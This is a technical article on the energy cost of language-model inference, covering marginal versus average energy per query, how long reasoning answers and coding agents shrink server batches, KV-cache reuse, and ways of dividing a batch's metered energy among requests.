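The average energy per token is a poor guide to how much energy one more query uses. On the Blackwell server, going from two requests per second to four raised power by 62 watts and output by 563 tokens per second. The extra tokens used 0.11 joules each (the marginal energy), while the average at four requests per second was 1.15 joules. Not sending a question to a half-empty server therefore saves about a tenth of the energy that the average suggests.

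The same holds for delayed work. If the operator of the 100 servers fills the 50 idle ones with 12 million delayed queries, its energy use rises by only 2,580 kWh, or 0.22 Wh per delayed query, because the idle machines were already drawing power. Total energy use is higher, but the average for all queries falls from 0.40 to 0.35 Wh.

#### The decision to build

The marginal energy of a query is low because somebody has already bought the machine and switched it on. On this view, the standby energy is attributed to the operator's decision to build capacity for an expected peak, and no individual user can change it today. This view is more useful for questions about electricity grids and planning permission, because a power company has to prepare for the data centre's maximum demand whether or not the batches are full.

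Per-query figures explain little at Google's scale, as the recent growth in its electricity use shows. Joshi's *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (2026), a critical account of the company's environmental report, puts that use at 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026) gives the increase as 37%, after 27% the year before, and links it to how fast Google is building data centres for AI.

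Using the additional 12 terawatt-hours would take about 50 trillion median text prompts at 0.24 Wh each, or 137 billion a day. That is more than ten times the roughly 10 billion web searches a day that Oviedo and colleagues cite for the dominant search platforms. Most of the growth must therefore come from other uses, which could include model training, cloud customers, AI features in other products, and long or complex requests that the median doesn't reflect. Oviedo and colleagues expect the greatest strain on grids to come from training, the speed of adoption and the concentration of new capacity in a few places.

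The weakness of this view is that companies build in response to demand. A single query doesn't lead a company to order a server, but a lasting rise in busy-hour traffic does, and each new server adds its own idle hours. Over a few years, the marginal energy of busy-hour use therefore approaches the full energy use of an additional server, including its idle time, as in the third rule in the table. If queries carry none of the idle energy, users have no reason to prefer quiet hours or smaller models.

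## What long answers and agents do to the batch

Most per-query energy figures are for a chat answer of a few hundred tokens, but a reasoning model may write thousands. An agent, a program that lets a model use tools such as a command line, calls the model many times on a text that grows as it works. Both use more tokens than a chat answer, and on a busy server they also leave room for fewer requests in the batch.

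### How a longer answer shrinks the batch

Every token of an answer stays in the KV cache until the answer ends. In the earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, about 610 requests with 500-token prompts and 500-token answers fitted in 60 GB of cache. With 7,000-token answers, each request holds an average of 4,000 tokens in the cache instead of 750, so only about 114 fit.

Each step still takes about 23 milliseconds, because as long as the cache is full, the chip reads the same 60 GB of cache and 16 GB of weights. At 650 watts that is 15 joules, spread over 610 tokens with the shorter answers and 114 with the long ones, or 0.024 and 0.13 joules per token. The long answer has 14 times as many tokens and each takes about five times as much energy, so it uses roughly 75 times the energy in total.

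This is close to a worst case. If the operator capped the batch well below 610, the short requests would leave part of the memory empty and the gap would be smaller.

### Reasoning compared with chat

Chung and colleagues compared models answering graduate-level science questions with reasoning switched on and holding ordinary conversations with it off, using each model's most efficient configuration on B200 GPUs. Reasoning answers averaged 6,988 tokens, about ten times the chat average of 717. They used 25 times as much energy, averaging 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh) per response compared with 184 joules (0.05 Wh) for chat.

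Qwen 3 32B can run in both modes, so it gives a comparison with the same weights on the same GPU.

| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Conversation | Reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens | 11 |
| Largest batch size | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Energy per token at batch size 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J | 1.5 |
| Energy per token at the largest batch size | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
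| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J | 23 |

The row for equal batch sizes separates the effect of longer texts from that of a smaller batch. With the same number of requests sharing the step, longer texts raised energy per token by a factor of 1.5, because each request had a larger cache to read. Shrinking the batch by three-quarters raised energy per token by a further factor of about 1.4.

Oviedo and colleagues' simulation gave 3.91 Wh for a long answer, with energy per token falling as answers get longer. If energy per token doubled instead, as it did for Qwen 3 32B, a 5,000-token answer would use about 11 Wh. That is a rough upper estimate, because eight H100s have more memory to spare than one B200, but 3.91 Wh still seems too low.

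#### Late tokens cost more than early ones

Yang and Armour measured how energy per token changes within a single run. They ran four reasoning configurations, which could generate up to 128,000 tokens per answer, on an RTX 5090 desktop card or a server with eight H100s. Energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high in the last 8,000 tokens of output as in the first 8,000.

The reason is visible in their server logs, where the cache stayed nearly full throughout while the number of running requests fell to between 0.19 and 0.37 of its initial level. GPU power stayed at 0.78 to 0.94 of its initial level, so the chips used almost as much power to produce far fewer tokens. A batch can also shrink at the end of a test as short answers finish and nothing replaces them, but that would have emptied the cache too.

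The operator's output limit can therefore greatly affect both scores and energy use. Yang and Armour used a limit of 32,000 tokens for their hardest benchmarks. Raising it improved scores on a 2026 mathematics competition by 7 to 25 points and multiplied energy use by 1.1 to 6.1. In 44 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. The median score rose by 4.5 points, but scores fell in eight of the comparisons.

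#### With one request at a time, the effect disappears

*Where Does the Energy Go?* tested Qwen3.8-27B on competition problems, one at a time, with and without reasoning. Reasoning lengthened the average answer from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens, but energy per token barely changed, from 29.75 to 29.80 joules. Because requests ran one at a time, longer answers could not shrink the batch, and one request's cache is small compared with the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model.

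On a full server, long answers use more energy per token than short ones. When requests are tested one at a time, energy per token is about the same for both. The usual single-request test therefore overstates the energy of short answers more than that of long ones, though it overstates both.

#### A most efficient length

Very short answers are also inefficient, because they spread the prompt's prefill over few tokens. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, fitted a formula to 13 dense models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, each running on one H100 with a batch limit of 1,024. In simplified form, energy per output token is

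A × (prompt length / answer length) + C × (prompt length + answer length / 2) + D,

where A, C and D depend on the model's design. The A term is the prompt's prefill, and it shrinks as the answer grows. The C term is the cache that each decode step reads, which on average holds the whole prompt and half the answer. D is the remaining work on each new token.

Energy per token is lowest where the falling A term and the rising C term balance, at an answer length proportional to the square root of the prompt length. In the measurements, efficiency generally peaked with 64-token prompts and answers of 128 to 256 tokens. The formula's average error was 12%, even though it uses the same constants for all 13 models.

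C also depends on how compact the model's cache is. With prompts and answers of 512 tokens, the formula gives 51 millijoules per token for OPT 1.3B and 14 for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size. Most of the gap comes from the cache, because OPT keeps separate keys and values for every attention head, while Llama shares each set among four heads. Longer answers would widen the gap.

### Agents that work one call at a time

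*Where Does the Energy Go?* also ran a coding agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The agent had the two-GPU server to itself and sent one request at a time. The whole server used 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times as much as under its heaviest chat load. One task took 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh.

The researchers give three reasons: the agent's requests had no others to share a batch with, its context grew with every turn, and it spent part of the time running tools. The study's mathematics problems, which also ran alone but used no tools, took 32 times as much energy per token as the busy chat server. The lack of batching therefore explains most of the gap, and the growing context and tool calls together account for the remaining factor of about two.

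GPU power was about 800 watts while the model generated text and about 150 watts while the agent ran commands or tests. The server's total power fell less, because the CPUs stayed busy. Later turns in a task used more energy mainly because they lasted longer.

A commercial service can serve other users during a tool call, so its GPUs would not sit idle. The factor of 63 therefore applies to an agent running on its own machine, not to a coding assistant that calls a busy provider. The long context is a problem in both cases.

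### Reusing the cached prompt

An agent's prompt begins with its standing instructions and a description of its tools, followed by the history of the task so far. Each call repeats nearly all of the previous one and adds a little at the end. Unless the server reuses its earlier computation, it must run prefill on the entire prompt at every call.

*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives an example of a three-turn conversation in which the server computes cache entries for 20 tokens without reusing earlier entries and 8 with reuse. Providers pass some of the saving on to customers. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of how agent developers use cache reuse, it can cut the price of the repeated tokens to about a tenth and the delay by up to 80%.

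The saving in energy is smaller. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) measured the energy an H100 used to answer 40 requests one at a time, all beginning with the same 8,192 tokens. Reuse cut energy per request from 496 to 399 joules with TensorRT-LLM. With vLLM, it cut energy per request by 24% to 31% from 443 joules. Decoding used most of the energy in this test because each request ran alone. On a full server, decoding uses much less energy per token, so prefill would be a larger share of the total and reuse would probably save a larger share too.

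#### What reuse does not remove

Reusing the cache skips the prefill, but each decode step still reads the whole cache. Suppose an agent on the toy server has a context of 100,000 tokens, already cached, and the model writes 400 tokens. The cache is 13 GB and takes 3.9 milliseconds to read, so reading it 400 times takes about 1.6 seconds. At 650 watts that is about 1,000 joules, or 0.28 Wh, not counting reads of the weights. For a chat with 1,300 tokens of context, reading the cache for an answer of the same length takes 13 joules.

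Only four such requests fit in 60 GB, so they also split the energy used to read the weights four ways instead of several hundred. If an agent's cache stays in GPU memory while the agent runs its tools, it takes up space that running requests could use, but if the server discards it, the next call has to run the prefill again.

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues used their formula to estimate that a prompt of 68,000 tokens, the median they cite for agents, would use 13 times the energy of an ordinary request. Reusing the cache would remove 93% of the prefill energy but none of the energy used to read the cache, so the request would still use 4.8 times as much as an ordinary one. Their measurements stop at prompts of 4,096 tokens, so both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data.

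#### Ten weeks of a coding assistant

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyses ten weeks of one engineer's use of the coding assistant Claude Code, covering 42 sessions and 0.99 billion tokens.

| Type of token | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|
| Read from the cache | 94.75% |
| New input, which the service stored in the cache | 4.87% |
| Output | 0.36% |
| New input that the service did not store | 0.02% |

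The service read about 260 cached tokens for each token it wrote. Within a session, the cached context per call grew from about 70,000 tokens at the start to 372,000 at the end.

The energy figures in the study are estimates, since Anthropic does not disclose what its servers use. A method that counts only output tokens gave about 10 kWh for the ten weeks. A model that also includes the energy of reading the cache gave 248 kWh, or 456 kWh without cache reuse, so reuse saved about 46%. Starting every task in a new session would have cut the 248 kWh by up to 61%, though the agent might have had to look up some information again.

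The token counts are much more certain than the energy estimates. Vartziotis and colleagues calibrated their model on requests with 500 tokens of prompt and 500 of answer, then applied it to contexts hundreds of times longer. Changing only the assumed size of the closed models moves the total between 105 and 585 kWh. Under one reading of the model, calculating cache reads at the energy per bit of an H100's memory would cut the total by a factor of 3.2. The researchers place their figures at or near the high end of the plausible range. Still, a method that counts only output tokens leaves out energy use that grows throughout the session.

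There are still few estimates for whole sessions. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published energy figures, lists 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 321 Wh for a session with a coding agent. The session figure has a range of 41 to 1,200 Wh and is based on two estimates.

Total token counts are a poor substitute for measuring energy. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared three systems of software-engineering agents. HyperAgent used the most energy, even though it had the fewest cached tokens and the fewest tokens overall.

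### Dividing a step's energy among its requests

When an agent with a long context shares a step with many short chats, the meter records a single total. There are several ways to divide it:

- Equal shares charge every request the same amount, as Google does among the prompts to each model.
- Division by token charges in proportion to prompt and answer tokens together.
- Division by phase counts an answer token as more expensive than a prompt token.
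- Division by memory multiplies the size of a request's cache by the number of steps it stays there.

All four add up to the metered total, so the total can't show which is right.

*JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules with the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a shared total among participants. A prompt's Shapley value is the average energy it adds to the batch, taken over every order in which the prompts could have joined. In the measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues, one prompt's prefill used 6.0 joules and two together used 6.8. Whichever prompt joins first adds 6.0 joules and the other adds 0.8, so each prompt's Shapley value is 3.4 joules.

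For a batch of eight, the calculation needs the energy of every possible subset, which takes 255 runs. Luo and colleagues did this for 80 groups of eight requests, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with static and continuous batching. They subtracted the GPU's idle power first, so they divided only the energy that the work added.

#### One batch under five rules

Their most extreme group ran on Qwen2.5-14B as a static batch and used 3,601 joules. The table below applies each rule to this group. The columns for equal shares, phase and memory follow from the token counts, and the phase column assumes that an answer token uses as much energy as 25 prompt tokens. The other two columns are from Luo and colleagues.

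| Request (prompt + answer tokens) | Equal | By token | By phase | By memory | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt (8,254 + 377) | 450 J | 2,528 J | 1,034 J | 2,646 J | 975 J |
| Long answer (1,017 + 512) | 450 J | 448 J | 808 J | 542 J | 932 J |
| Short prompt (39 + 376) | 450 J | 122 J | 552 J | 71 J | 533 J |
| Very short (36 + 38) | 450 J | 22 J | 58 J | 2 J | 30 J |
| Other four together | 1,801 J | 483 J | 1,149 J | 340 J | 1,131 J |

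Dividing the energy by token count assigns the long prompt 2.6 times its Shapley value, because this method counts prompt and answer tokens equally. The chip processes thousands of prompt tokens in parallel, whereas each answer token needs its own step. Dividing the energy equally among requests assigns the 38-token answer 15 times its Shapley value.

Division by phase comes closest here, but the result depends on how many prompt tokens an answer token is assumed to equal. The long prompt's share is 1,780 joules if that ratio is 5 and 768 joules if it is 100. The ratio is also hard to estimate from metered energy. Luo and colleagues estimated it from the total energy of whole batches, and the resulting rule was barely more accurate than counting tokens. When they fitted the same two token counts to measured Shapley values instead, the error fell by about two-thirds for static batches and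 by about 40% under continuous batching.

Across all the groups, dividing energy by token assigned roughly a quarter of each batch's energy to the wrong requests, with both kinds of batching. The error was smallest for chat, where the requests resemble each other, and largest for mixtures of long and short prompts. A rule based on each request's energy when served alone was much more accurate, but an operator can't run every request a second time to measure this. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a small formula on the measured values. It uses only token counts and was more accurate than either rule.

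#### Requests that never got into the batch

The Shapley value is a convention about fairness, not a physical measurement. In these tests it also leaves out an important effect of long contexts, which is how many other requests they would keep out of a full server. The eight requests total about 12,000 tokens, far too few to fill an 80 GB GPU, so the tests show only what the long prompt added to the other seven requests.

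On the toy server, a request with a 100,000-token context takes the space of about 130 chats. If those chats are waiting in a queue, the long request delays them and leaves fewer requests to share the reading of the weights. Division by memory, which looks absurd in the table, assigns energy according to that space. It makes more sense than division by phase when memory limits the batch, and less when there is memory to spare. A server can move from one condition to the other within a day, or as soon as a few agents connect.
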